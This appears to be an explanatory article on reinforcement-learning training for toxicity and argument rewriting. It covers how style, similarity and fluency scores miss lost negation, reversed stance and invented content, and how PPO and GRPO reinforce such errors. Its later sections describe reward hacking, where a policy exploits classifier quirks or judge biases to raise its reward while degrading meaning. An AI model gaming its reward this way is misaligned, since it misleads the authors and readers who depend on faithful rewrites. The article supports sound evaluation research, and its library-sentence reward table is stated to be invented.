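# Reinforcement learning for style and toxicity rewriting: how the reward produces fluent but off-target text

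## What is an off-target rewrite?

Text style transfer means rewriting a text to change its style while keeping its content the same. Hu, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Text Style Transfer*, illustrate it with roughly the same plan at two levels of formality: "let's hang out on Sunday afternoon!" suits a friend, and "We will arrange a meeting on Sunday afternoon" suits a professional email.

The distinction between style and content is partly a convenience. Researchers who build these systems mostly use "style" to mean whatever label a collection of texts carries, such as formal or informal, positive or negative. Hu and colleagues concede that this is arguable for sentiment, since a program that turns a negative restaurant review into a positive one has changed what the reviewer claimed. Rude and hostile writing raises the same problem, because the hostility is often part of the message.

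Detoxification is the branch of style transfer that turns a toxic text into a non-toxic one with the same meaning. *The Tatoxa System for Text Detoxification in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) presents it as an alternative to deleting posts, and cites a 2025 competition in 15 languages where automatic systems were still far from the human baseline. According to *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* (2025), each input in the competition was a single sentence with at least one instance of toxic language. The definition of toxicity in such data can be quite narrow. *Multilingual and Explainable Text Detoxification with Parallel Corpora* (2024) covers vulgar and profane wording but leaves out deep insults and hatred of groups. Under that restriction, replacing a swear word is often enough to detoxify a sentence.

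*LLM-based Rewriting of Inappropriate Argumentation using Reinforcement Learning from Machine Feedback* (Ziegenbein, Skitalinskaya and colleagues, 2024) defines appropriateness rewriting as making whole arguments from online discussions more appropriate while preserving as much of their content as possible. Because the fault may lie in what the author said as well as in how they said it, the rewrite may delete content and add new content. Detoxification does not allow such changes, and allowing them makes it harder to tell when a rewrite has gone wrong.

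In all these tasks, the rewrite must have the target style, keep the meaning and read fluently. *Mind the Style Gap* (2025) lists these as the traditional dimensions of evaluation, and the difficulty is satisfying all three at once. *Civil Rephrases Of Toxic Texts With Self-Supervised Transformers* (Laugier, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2021) included two deliberately useless systems in its tests of comment rewriting. One copied the toxic comment unchanged and scored 100% on similarity to the original and 0% on civility. The other ignored the input and returned a random civil comment, which scored 100% on civility and 20% on similarity. The output of both systems was fluent because people had written it.

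An off-target rewrite is a less extreme case of the same thing. It does well on some of the criteria but fails the task, most often by changing or losing the author's meaning.

### What makes an argument inappropriate

Argumentation researchers use the definition from Ziegenbein, Lange and colleagues' *Modeling Appropriate Language in Argumentation* (2023). The paper defines inappropriateness rather than appropriateness, to leave as much room as possible for free speech. It gives four main reasons an argument can be inappropriate, with nine more specific reasons under them. Annotators applied this scheme to 2,191 arguments from debates, question-and-answer forums and reviews, and judged 1,182 inappropriate, many for more than one reason.

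| Reason | What it covers | Arguments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Toxic emotions | Emotional appeals that are deceptive, or too intense to let the reader weigh the issue | 594 |
| Missing commitment | The author does not take the issue seriously, or rejects opposing views out of hand | 735 |
| Missing intelligibility | The meaning is unclear, the text leaves the issue, or the reasoning does not connect | 774 |
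| Other reasons | Severe spelling and grammar errors, and anything not covered above | 108 |

Swearing accounts for little of this. In one example, from an abortion debate, the writer compares ending a pregnancy after rape to cutting off an arm you broke in a fight because it would remind you of the fight, and tells anyone who would cut it off to see a psychiatrist. The annotators marked excessive intensity, unclear meaning and missing openness to other views. A rewriter can drop the capital letters and rows of exclamation marks without changing the meaning. But the writer really does dismiss everyone who disagrees, so a version that sounds open has the writer conceding something they did not concede. In appropriateness rewriting, the demand for a new style can therefore conflict with the demand for the same meaning, even when the scoring program makes no mistakes.

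People also disagree about where the line runs. The annotators were unanimous on whether an argument was inappropriate in 60% of cases.

### Why researchers use trial and score

The obvious way to teach a model to rewrite is to train it on pairs of a bad text and a good human rewrite, but such pairs are scarce. Laugier and colleagues asked crowdworkers to make 500 toxic sentences civil, with five workers per sentence, and got 427 usable rewrites out of 2,500 answers, a yield of 17.1%. Part of the loss came from the difficulty of checking the workers. The rest was unavoidable, because a comment that consists only of insults or threats has no civil version that keeps its content. *Multilingual and Explainable Text Detoxification with Parallel Corpora* reports a better yield on milder material, though still only 1,103 rewrites from 3,521 toxic German sentences. In *Text Detoxification*, Yu,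 Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out that cost and the strain of working with abusive text add to the problem. They also found pairs in the existing data whose "good" half had drifted away from the original. No pairs existed for inappropriate arguments when the 2024 work began.

A large language model can write the missing half of each pair. Moskovskiy, Sushko and colleagues (2025) used this method in *SynthDetoxM* to produce 16,000 pairs in four languages. Pairs made this way reflect the writing style of the model that produced them. In *LLM in the Loop*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) trained the same small model once on human-written pairs and once on pairs from GPT-4o-mini, with toxic texts from the same source. The version trained on GPT-4o-mini's pairs scored higher on fluency (0.91 against 0.71) but lower on content preservation (0.70 against 0.85). Yuan and colleagues judged the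 overall quality to be on par with human annotation, but the result looks worse for anyone who cares mainly about meaning.

Labels on single texts are much easier to find than pairs. The comment collection that Laugier and colleagues used has about two million entries with toxicity ratings. Such labels are enough to train a classifier, a program that estimates whether a text is toxic or inappropriate. The remaining problem is getting a rewriting model to learn from the classifier's estimates. This is hard with ordinary training because a language model produces text by choosing one word after another, and the calculation normally used to adjust a network does not pass through those choices.

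Reinforcement learning can train a language model to rewrite inappropriate arguments without anyone supplying correct rewrites. The model, called the policy in this setting, reads an argument and writes one or more rewrites. Scoring programs grade each rewrite, typically one program for the target style and another for similarity to the original, and a formula combines the grades into a single number, the reward. The training procedure then adjusts the model so that rewrites with a high reward become more likely and those with a low reward become less likely. The reward is the only thing that steers the model towards good rewrites.

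The reward can come from people or from programs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's outputs and say which they prefer, and a separate reward model learns to predict those preferences. With machine feedback, classifiers and other automatic measures score the outputs instead. Ziegenbein and colleagues used machine feedback in 2024, with an existing similarity measure and an existing appropriateness classifier. They chose it because such classifiers already exist for many properties, and because the designer can decide explicitly how much each property should count, which a general preference judgment does not allow. The reward still depends on human judgment, since the appropriateness classifier was trained on the annotated arguments described above. But the annotators judged only arguments that people had written for people. They never saw machine rewrites,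 including the kind produced by a model trained to raise the classifier's score.

### How a rewrite can miss

A rewrite can be off-target in at least six ways: near-copy, refusal, deletion of content, bland generalisation, reversed stance and invented content. A single sentence can show several of these.

A near-copy keeps the author's meaning but leaves the offence in place. Yu and colleagues tested detoxification systems on a standard set of human-written pairs. They trained T5, a small text-to-text model, on those pairs, and its outputs scored 88.64 out of 100 for similarity, compared with 77.33 for the human rewrites. However, a classifier rated only 62.74% of T5's outputs as non-toxic, compared with 95.53% of the human rewrites. Removing an insult properly requires some change to the original, so very high similarity can be a sign of failure.

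Refusal is the opposite error to copying the input. The model returns a polite apology that is fluent and non-toxic but unrelated to the input. When Yuan and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini 11,905 hate-speech posts to rewrite, it at first failed on 4,103 of them. A second, more detailed prompt worked on 474 of those. Some of the remaining failures may be reasonable, since human annotators also give up on texts that have no content worth keeping. Automatic scores catch both copying and refusal fairly well. Moskovskiy and colleagues note that a copied text usually gets a low style score and a refusal a low similarity score, so the product of the two scores is low in either case.

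The other four are harder to catch because the rewrite stays somewhere near the topic. The best collection of examples is the appendix of *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning* (Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth, 2026), which prints real edits that human judges rated lowest. These edits were chosen because they are bad, so they don't show how often such edits happen. For the systems that rewrite whole arguments, a comparison program also had to match old and new passages afterward, and it may sometimes have paired a new sentence with an old one it did not replace.

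Deletion of content is the hardest kind to notice. In one of these edits, the author lists things you are better off doing: not smoking, exercising five times a week, chewing 15 times before swallowing, not running with scissors. Llama 3.1, before any reinforcement learning, replaced the list with a remark that it is better to follow "these habits" for your health than to be forced to by law, which removed both the habits and the joke. Language models tend to shorten what they rewrite. *CLEAR* (2025), a study of argument rewriting, measured average reductions in length from about 5% to 37%. Some cuts can improve an inappropriate argument by removing repetition or a digression. A deletion is off target when it removes the author's point or the support for it.

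Bland generalisation keeps the topic but removes the writer's position. *Chinese Toxic Language Mitigation via Sentiment Polarity Consistent Rewrites* (2025) describes models that default to politeness regardless of the original tone, and argues that anger, sarcasm and dissatisfaction are part of what the user meant. That seems right for complaints and political comment. "I am furious about this decision" can be civil, and removing the fury changes what the writer said they felt. Something similar happens to opinions in longer texts. For *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had 100 people write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, 55 of them with access to a language model. Extensive use of the model was associated with a nearly 70% increase in essays that took no side. The experimenters randomly assigned access to the model but not how much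 people used it, so people with weaker opinions may have used it more.

A rewrite can also reverse the writer's stance. Laugier and colleagues' system, which did not use reinforcement learning, rewrote a comment that called a post the most idiotic the writer had ever read. The new version called it "the most important thing" the writer had read on the thread. They suspect this happens because toxic comments in the training data are mostly negative and civil ones are more often positive, so a model that learns to sound civil also learns to express approval. Reversals can be much smaller. One student essay in the study by Abdulhai and colleagues argued that America may not be ready for self-driving cars because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku, instructed to correct only the grammar, changed this to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". The essay's conclusion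 stayed roughly the same, but the reason given for it now supported the other side.

Invented content is the most startling of the six. The 2026 appendix has two examples from a model trained with a reward that weighted appropriateness and similarity equally. One edit replaces "This is no different" with a claim that the government mandates medical screening for women who want to run for office. The other replaces a statement that there are ways to avoid "the situation of abortion" with a claim that thousands of people are waiting to adopt a baby and that the woman could give hers up. The adoption claim is at least relevant to the debate, and the author might agree with it, but the author did not make it. As a rough indication of frequency, Laugier and colleagues checked 100 outputs of their older system by hand and found unrelated content in 34% and unnecessary additions in 17%.

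Their shortest example shows how the kinds overlap. "Dubya was a moron", about George W. Bush, became "dubya was a republican". Changing one word removed the criticism and added a neutral fact that the author never mentioned.

Several of these cases come from models that had no reinforcement learning for the task, so the reward is not always the cause. Some of these faults are present before training with a reward begins. That training can weaken them, leave them unchanged or make them worse, depending on whether they affect the scores.

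Readers can't detect such errors from fluency alone. The sentence about women running for office is grammatical, calm and specific, and someone who reads it in a discussion thread has no reason to suspect that the original comment was four words long and said something else. Automatic fluency measures that use only the rewrite can't detect these errors either. One common measure counts text as fluent if it is predictable to a language model. By that measure, the outputs of Laugier and colleagues' system were more fluent than the human rewrites, even though a third of the outputs they checked contained unrelated content. The author, or anyone else who compared the two versions, would notice immediately. During training with machine feedback, no person makes that comparison, so the similarity score has to detect the change in meaning.

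## How is a rewrite scored, and what do the scores miss?

Suppose someone writes, "You idiots, the city should not close the library." One civil rewrite is "The library ought to stay open." Another is "The city should close the library", which drops the insult but also the "not", reversing the writer's position. Most automatic metrics score the two rewrites about equally or score the wrong one higher, for reasons that vary by metric.

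Researchers test a score by collecting human ratings of many rewrites and computing the correlation between the ratings and the score. A correlation of 1 means the two rise together perfectly, 0 means they are unrelated, and a negative value means the score tends to rise as the ratings fall.

### Style

The style score is usually the output of a classifier:

style score = P(target style | rewrite)

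For detoxification, this score is the estimated probability that the rewrite is non-toxic, which some researchers round to 0 or 1. The formula does not include the original text. Neither version of the library sentence contains an insult, so both should score close to 1.

A style classifier doesn't check whether a rewrite keeps the original meaning, which other scores are meant to do. But classifiers also make mistakes about style. They learn from labelled texts in which certain words go with certain labels, so a change of words can raise the score without improving the text. *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics* (Pauli, Augenstein and Assent, 2025) describes an extreme case from earlier research, in which adding words typical of the target style to an unchanged source sentence can be enough to game an evaluation. The copied sentence keeps the similarity score high,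 and the added words raise the classifier's score.

A classifier can also learn to treat the name of a social group as a sign of toxicity if the name appears mostly in abusive comments in the training data. A policy trained with that classifier is then rewarded for removing the name, even from a sentence that defends the group. The result might look like one of the five sample rewrites that Yu and colleagues put in a prompt for their baseline models. The original claims that the Catholic Church is more welcoming to an unrepentant serial rapist than to a married homosexual. The sample rewrite, "The church is full of unrighteous people", drops both the group and the comparison that was the point of the sentence. A toxicity classifier can't detect this loss because its only input is the rewrite. The agreement studies described below don't separate out errors caused by group names, so it is unclear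 how much they matter for rewriting.

Implicit toxicity produces the opposite error. "People like you shouldn't be allowed near a ballot box" contains no slur or swear word, so a classifier that relies on such words will label it non-toxic. A rewriter then gets a perfect score for leaving it unchanged. Yu and colleagues report that their own system handled implicit toxicity poorly. They attribute this to a lack of such examples in the training data and add that human annotators sometimes miss it too.

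Classifiers agree only modestly with people about style. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation* (Mukherjee, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) compared automatic scores with human ratings of rewrites by GPT-3.5, Llama 2, Mistral and several smaller models. For English detoxification, human ratings of style had a correlation of 0.36 with the classifier's yes-or-no verdicts and 0.39 with its probabilities. GPT-4's ratings of the same rewrites had a correlation of 0.74 with the human ratings.

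Protasov, Babakov and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Text Style Transfer*, tried to improve the classifier score instead of replacing it. They point out that the classifier's raw probability depends on its calibration and ignores how toxic the original was. Their score compares the classifier's outputs for the original, the system's rewrite and a human rewrite. A system's rewrite gets 0 if the classifier rates it more toxic than the original, and 1 if the classifier rates it at least as clean as the human rewrite. On about 16,600 rewrites by 20 systems in nine languages, this score agreed with native speakers' ratings better than the raw probability did in every language except English. But it needs a human rewrite of every input, and those are scarce.

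### Word overlap, word matching and reconstruction

The oldest similarity scores count shared words. BLEU comes from machine translation, where, as Hu and colleagues explain, it measures how many of the word sequences in a translation also occur in a reference. For sequences of n words, the basic quantity is

pₙ = (n-word sequences in the rewrite that the original also contains) / (all n-word sequences in the rewrite)

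BLEU measures how many of the output's words and short word sequences also appear in a reference text, and it penalises very short outputs. It was designed to compare machine translations with human ones, but researchers without human rewrites often use the original text as the reference. Suppose the original is "The city should not close the library". The rewrite "The city should close the library" reverses the meaning, but all six of its words and four of its five word pairs occur in the original. "The library ought to stay open" keeps the meaning but scores much lower, because only two of its six words and one of its five pairs occur in the original.

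Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, replaced exact matching with a comparison of vectors. A language model turns each word into a vector that depends on the surrounding words, and each word is then paired with its closest counterpart in the other text. With original x and rewrite y, and all vectors scaled to length 1,

recall = (1/|x|) Σᵢ maxⱼ (xᵢ · yⱼ)

precision = (1/|y|) Σⱼ maxᵢ (xᵢ · yⱼ)

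BERTScore = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

This gives credit for synonyms, so "ought to" can match "should", but it gives no extra weight to the words the meaning depends on. The original library sentence has nine words, so "not" makes up one-ninth of the recall average, the same as "idiots". If the rewrite drops "not", its term still doesn't fall to zero, because the formula matches it with the most similar remaining word. Every word in the wrong version also appears in the original in nearly the same context, so precision should stay close to its maximum.

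Another method, reconstruction, gives a language model the rewrite y and measures the log probability it assigns to the original x, log P(x | y), averaged over the words of x. A rewrite that leaves out half an argument makes that half hard to recover, so the score somewhat penalizes deletion. But it also penalizes removing insults and spelling mistakes, which are hard to recover from a clean rewrite, and the surest way to score high is to copy the original. Averaging also weakens the penalty for reversing the meaning. If a rewrite drops the "not" from a nine-word original, only one of the nine words becomes improbable.

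Pauli and colleagues run the calculation in the other direction and allow for the change of style. Their method estimates how probable each word of the rewrite is, given the original, under three instructions: rewrite in the target style, paraphrase, or repeat. It keeps the highest of the three probabilities for each word and averages the logarithms:

content = (1/n) Σᵢ log max(pᵢ(restyle), pᵢ(paraphrase), pᵢ(repeat))

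A word lowers the score only if none of the three instructions makes it likely. In the wrong version of the library sentence, "close" comes right after "should", where a good model would assign "not" a high probability under all three instructions, so the score ought to drop there. An omission at the end of a text would be harder to catch, because the method mainly scores words that are present.

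### Sentence embeddings, negation and stance

The most common similarity score today turns each whole text into a single vector, called an embedding, and measures the angle between the two:

similarity = (v(x) · v(y)) / (‖v(x)‖ ‖v(y)‖)

Yu and colleagues used a score of this kind in their reward, and the 2025 detoxification competition used one in its evaluation. The score relies on a single vector to represent everything about a text, and that vector mostly reflects the topic.

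*This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (Anschütz, Miguel Lozano and Groh, 2023) shows how this applies to the word "not". Some of its results, from a collection of translations with planted errors, are below. The figures show how much each kind of error lowered the score from a widely used sentence-embedding model and from BLEURT, a network trained to imitate human ratings of translations.

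| Damage to the sentence | Fall in BLEURT | Fall in embedding similarity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replaced by an unrelated sentence | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| Words shuffled | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| Negation added or removed | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Word replaced by its opposite | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Word misspelled | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Number replaced | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Under the embedding model, reversing a sentence's meaning lowers the similarity score only a seventh as much as replacing it with an unrelated sentence. Changing a number lowers the score less than a spelling mistake does under both measures. During training, a small gain on another score can offset a drop of 0.14 in similarity.

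Anschütz and colleagues then retrained the embedding model, mainly on pairs of sentences in which one negated or paraphrased the other. The retrained model was more sensitive to negation, which lowered the score by 0.65 instead of 0.14. But it was less sensitive to a replaced name, which lowered the score by 0.04 instead of 0.12, and it was worse at finding relevant documents in a standard benchmark.

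An author's stance can also change without any "not" appearing or disappearing. *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval* (Sparacino, Toni and Dejl, 2026) tested whether embedding models could find arguments that support or attack a given claim, as requested. With the strongest of the three models, 39.7% of the retrieved arguments were about the right claim but took the wrong side. Deleting the word that named the desired side, such as "supporting", changed the similarity to those wrong-side arguments by only 0.036 on average. Adding a second model that read the claim and the argument together only reduced the wrong-side share to 38.5%.

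Fine-tuning on pairs of opposed arguments cut the error to 2%, but on a different test set, the share of arguments with the right stance but the wrong topic rose from 5.6% to 12.9%. Finding arguments differs from checking a rewrite because the search query contains an instruction as well as a claim. However, a rewrite usually shares far more wording with its original than an argument does with a search query, so a change of stance is probably no easier to detect in a rewrite.

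### Do similarity scores agree with people?

Automatic scores agree fairly well with human ratings on ordinary data, which is a large part of why people still use them. Pauli and colleagues tested eight ways of measuring content preservation on existing human ratings, including those from the 2024 work on inappropriate arguments. They suspected that the examples made the results look good. In most existing data, successful rewrites stay close to the original wording and failed ones depart from it, so a score that measures only closeness of wording will appear to measure whether the meaning was preserved.

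They therefore built 500 test samples, each with a source sentence and two rewrites. One rewrite changes the style strongly but keeps the content, while the other stays closer to the original wording but contains a deliberate error. For example, the headline "President of China lunches with Brazilian President" has to become more positive. The faithful rewrite has the "Great Presidents" of the two countries strengthening "important ties over lunch". In the faulty one, the Chinese president "enjoys lunches with the Brazilian first lady". Three people rated every sample.

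The table gives correlations with human ratings of content preservation. The first two columns are from Pauli and colleagues, who used Llama 3 70B as the language-model judge, and the third is from Mukherjee and colleagues, who used GPT-4.

| Score | Argument rewrites | Planted errors | English detoxification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BLEU | 0.59 | −0.17 | 0.14 |
| BERTScore | 0.70 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
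| Embedding similarity | 0.62 | 0.01 | 0.28 |
| BLEURT | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Language-model judge | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.46 |

BERTScore is the best measure in the first column and nearly useless in the second. The likelihood method of Pauli and colleagues reached 0.57 on the planted errors with an 8-billion-parameter model but failed on the sentiment examples. On the 50 detoxification samples, BERTScore and embedding similarity had no detectable relation to the human ratings, while the judge reached 0.72.

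The planted-error test is deliberately unfair to similarity scores, because the unfaithful rewrite always keeps more of the original wording. We can't learn much from it about how often a score is wrong on an average output. But it is more relevant to reinforcement learning than a correlation measured on the outputs of ordinary systems. Training searches for outputs that score highly, so if fluent, inoffensive, slightly wrong sentences score highly, they won't stay rare. The correlation may not hold for a policy trained for thousands of steps to raise that same score.

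A score's reliability also depends on the language. In Hindi detoxification, Mukherjee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.62 for BERTScore, which was three times the English figure and higher than GPT-4's in Hindi. Human ratings are also imperfect. Protasov and colleagues found that in five of nine languages, similarity to the toxic original alone agreed with the raters best, although they had expected a score that also compared the rewrite with a good human version to do better. They suspect that raters reward closeness to the original wording and mark down good paraphrases. If so, raters and similarity scores agree partly because both give higher marks to copied text.

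### Fluency

The common fluency measure based on predictability is called perplexity, and lower values mean a more predictable text. For a text of n words,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σₜ log p(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁))

where p is the probability that the model gives each word after reading the words before it. A ten-word sentence in which every word has probability 1/10 has a perplexity of 10. Replace one word with a rarer one of probability 1/10,000, keep the rest the same, and the perplexity doubles to about 20. The rarer word may be grammatical and exactly what the author meant, but the formula makes no distinction between an unusual choice and a mistake. The way to lower perplexity is to choose the expected word each time, which favours common phrases over names, dialect, jokes and precise detail.

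Perplexity is also a poor predictor of human fluency ratings. In English detoxification, Mukherjee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.06 between GPT-2's perplexity and human ratings, and a rank correlation of 0.00. With GPT-4 as the judge, the correlation was only 0.16. One likely reason is that nearly everything modern systems write is fluent, so there is little variation for any score to measure.

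An acceptability classifier checks only whether a sentence is grammatical. Yu and colleagues used one trained on sentences labeled for grammaticality, and it accepted 88.23% of the human rewrites in their test set. Llama 3.1, with no training for the task, scored 98.98% on the rewrites it did not refuse to write, but their similarity to the original was 52.44, far below that of the human rewrites. DetoxLLM, which was trained on ChatGPT's rewrites, shows the same pattern, with 97.62% acceptable and a similarity of 59.15. Chatbot prose seems to typically get a near-perfect acceptability score, even when it strays far from the author's text. The human rewrites kept more of the original, presumably including some of its rough grammar.

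A classifier can instead compare the sentence before and after an edit and judge whether the edit made it worse, as in the 2026 work on human-like editing. This avoids penalizing a rewriter for mistakes in the original. However, the classifier can't determine whether the edit preserved the meaning unless it was trained to check for that.

Some published "fluency" figures measure similarity to a human rewrite. The 2024 multilingual detoxification competition used the overlap of short letter sequences between the system's rewrite and a human one. Protasov and colleagues found that this measure had almost no correlation with human fluency ratings in five of nine languages, including English. The 2025 competition switched to xCOMET, a translation metric. *ylmmcl at Multilingual Text Detoxification 2025* (Lai-Lopez, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as measuring similarity to human rewrites.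 Similarity is reasonable to measure, but a fluent and faithful rewrite can score lower because it uses different words.

Both versions of the library sentence are short, ordinary and grammatical. Any small difference in their fluency scores is unrelated to the missing "not".

### Language models as judges

A language-model judge receives a prompt with the original, the rewrite and the target style, and returns a score, often from 1 to 5. With this information, the judge can treat the removal of "idiots" as a success and the removal of "not" as a failure. This is probably why the 70-billion-parameter judge did so well on the planted errors. Its success was not limited to errors written by another model. GPT-4o-mini wrote 400 of those 500 samples, but the judge also scored 0.80 and 0.72 on the two sets that Pauli and colleagues wrote by hand.

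How well a model judges rewrites depends heavily on its size and training. On the English detoxification ratings of Mukherjee and colleagues, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters reached an agreement of only 0.20 for style and 0.25 for content, far below GPT-4. Protasov and colleagues fine-tuned a model of the same size on human ratings of 14 systems and tested it on six others. It had the highest agreement on toxicity in five of nine languages and was at or near the top on content in seven. A small model can apparently work as a judge if it is trained on enough human ratings of the same task.

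Protasov and colleagues also found that a similarity score using both the original and a human rewrite beat all six off-the-shelf judges on content in six languages. This need not contradict the planted-error result, because the two studies used different material. Protasov and colleagues scored the ordinary outputs of competition systems and had human rewrites to compare them with, and both conditions favour similarity scores.

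*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric‑Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) lists four biases that earlier studies had found in judges: they prefer long answers, answers that agree with the user, text that describes itself as good, and surface features such as certain wordings or layouts. None of that research concerned rewriting. If the biases carry over, a judge would tend to overrate padded and agreeable rewrites. Agreeable rewrites are a particular risk when the original author meant to disagree.

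### Training on one scorer and evaluating with another

A score can serve as the reward during training, the measure of success afterwards, or both. If the same classifier provides both, a high final score shows only that training raised the reward. Any classifier error that the policy learned to exploit also raises the final score.

Most researchers avoid this by evaluating with a different model that does the same job in much the same way. Yu and colleagues rewarded their policy with a toxicity classifier trained on their own task data and with one sentence-embedding model, then evaluated it with a toxicity classifier trained on another collection of comments and with another embedding model. Their best system scored 95.98 for style and 82.39 for similarity, above the human rewrites on both, and they conclude that it outperformed the human annotators. Changing the classifier rules out the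 possibility that the policy had merely learned the quirks of one network, but changing the embedding model gives much weaker evidence that the rewrites preserve meaning. Both similarity scores measure the angle between two sentence vectors, so a rewrite that loses a "not" and passes the first is likely to pass the second for the same reason.

Their fluency scores are more informative in one respect, because the reward did not include fluency and so the scores were free to fall. Llama 3.1 produced 93.14% acceptable sentences after ordinary training on the full set of human pairs, and 88.38% after less of this training followed by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning was not the only difference between the two models, so the drop may have other causes. The lower score is also about the same as that of the human rewrites.

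The same problem can arise without reinforcement learning. Lai-Lopez and colleagues checked each rewrite with their own toxicity classifier and rewrote it again if the estimated probability of toxicity was above 0.5. The final system had the best official style score of their attempts, 0.922, but somewhat lower similarity. The official score came from a different classifier, but this kind of filter still selects for any errors the two classifiers share.

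A scorer is independent if it does not make the same mistakes as the reward, even if both use the same model. Wang and colleagues showed this by deliberately biasing a reward. They trained a small model with GRPO on medical questions and on instruction-following tasks. The reward was an ordinary judge's mark plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature, such as self-praise. In six of the eight combinations of task and feature, the total reward kept climbing while the ordinary judge's mark stalled or fell. Both judges ran on the same underlying language model, but the ordinary mark exposed the problem because it did not include the bonus. By the same logic, a person who reads the original next to the rewrite is a good check, while two embedding models from different laboratories are a poor check on each other if a missing "not" changes neither model's score much.

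## How do PPO and GRPO change the model, and why does the text stay fluent?

At each position in a rewrite, a language model gives every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a probability based on the original text and the tokens already written. The probability of the whole rewrite is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Ziegenbein and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO) in 2024 to make high-reward rewrites more probable, and Yu and colleagues used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) for the same purpose. The two procedures differ mainly in how they determine whether a reward was good or bad.

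### One training step

GRPO is the simpler of the two. It comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which describes the training of a model for mathematics problems. One step goes like this:

1. The policy writes several rewrites of the same original, picking words at random according to their probabilities.
2. The scoring programs give each rewrite a reward.
3. The procedure compares each reward with the others in the group and turns it into an advantage.
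4. It adjusts the network so that the words of rewrites with a positive advantage become more probable, and the words of those with a negative advantage less probable.

For a group of G rewrites with rewards R₁ … R_G, the advantage of rewrite i is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

In this example, the policy rewrites the library sentence in the four ways shown below, the last of which is an unchanged copy. The reward is the average of a style score and a similarity score. The reward values are invented, but they reflect the scoring faults described in the previous section.

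| Rewrite | Reward | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The city should close the library. | 0.90 | +1.26 |
| The library ought to stay open. | 0.80 | +0.63 |
| I'm sorry, but I can't help with that. | 0.60 | −0.63 |
| You idiots, the city should not close the library. | 0.50 | −1.26 |

The mean reward is 0.70 and the standard deviation is 0.158. The step makes the first two rewrites more likely, but it gives twice as much weight to the one that reverses the writer's position, because that one shares more wording with the original.

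In its basic form, the adjustment to the network's weights is proportional to

Σᵢ Aᵢ Σₜ ∇ log π(wᵢₜ | original, earlier words)

where π is the policy, wᵢₜ is word t of rewrite i, and ∇ log π is the direction in which to move the weights to make that word more probable. The sum covers only texts that the policy actually wrote. A text with a probability of one in a billion will almost certainly never turn up in training, so no reward can reinforce it, however high. This is one reason the output stays fluent: the policy starts as a fluent writer and learns from its own samples.

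### Limiting each update

Writing and scoring rewrites is slow, so it is tempting to make many updates from the same batch. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, report that this often changes the policy so much that it does serious damage. Their solution compares each word's current probability with its probability under the policy that wrote the batch:

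ρₜ = π(wₜ | …) / π_old(wₜ | …)

Training then maximises, for each word,

min( ρₜAₜ , clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aₜ )

The clip function limits the ratio to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, where ε is typically 0.2. If a word had probability 0.50 and a positive advantage, the objective stops rising once the probability reaches 0.60. With a negative advantage, it stops rising once the probability falls to 0.40. Because the objective uses the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms, a move in the wrong direction still counts in full. Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without it.

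GRPO uses the same clipped objective. Because π_old is updated during training, many small clipped steps can still add up to a large change from the starting model. Yu and colleagues' published formula for detoxification has the reference model in the denominator instead of π_old, which would limit the total change. This may be an error in the write-up, since they kept most of the default settings of a standard software library.

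### PPO's value model

PPO does not need a group of rewrites. It trains a second network, the value model, to predict from the original and the words so far how much reward is still to come. Write V(sₜ) for the prediction just before word t, and rₜ for any reward that arrives with that word. Leaving out discounting of later rewards, the advantage is

δₜ = rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Aₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

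where λ, between 0 and 1, sets how far ahead the calculation looks. If the expected reward falls after a certain word, that word gets a negative δ. PPO can therefore treat the words of one rewrite differently, at least in principle.

In practice, the scoring programs grade only the finished text, so the value model has to estimate each word's contribution from a single number at the end. *DeepSeekMath* gives two reasons for doing without a value model: this difficulty, and the memory and compute needed for a model that is typically about as large as the policy. A value model has a further limitation in rewriting. It predicts reward, so if the reward hardly falls when the "not" disappears, an accurate value model will predict almost no fall.

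### One advantage for every word

GRPO gives every word of a rewrite the same advantage. In the library example, each word of "The city should close the library" gets +1.26. Most of those words are faithful to the original, but the update also reinforces the jump from "should" to "close", which changed the meaning. In the copied sentence, only "You idiots" is at fault, but every word gets −1.26, including the "not" that a good rewrite in this form would need.

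The problem grows with length. In a 200-word argument, one invented sentence gets the same advantage as the ten faithful sentences around it. If the faithful sentences raise the reward above the group's average, the invented one also becomes more probable.

Sharing one advantage adds noise, but it does not by itself teach the model to drift. An invented sentence will appear alongside both good and bad text, and over enough samples only its average effect on the reward remains. If dropping "not" reliably lowered the reward, training would eventually teach the policy to keep it, though slowly. If dropping it doesn't change the reward, or raises it as in the table, more samples won't help. A reward that combines several scores has the same problem, because the advantage depends only on the total. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) shows that an easily earned score can then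 crowd out a harder one.

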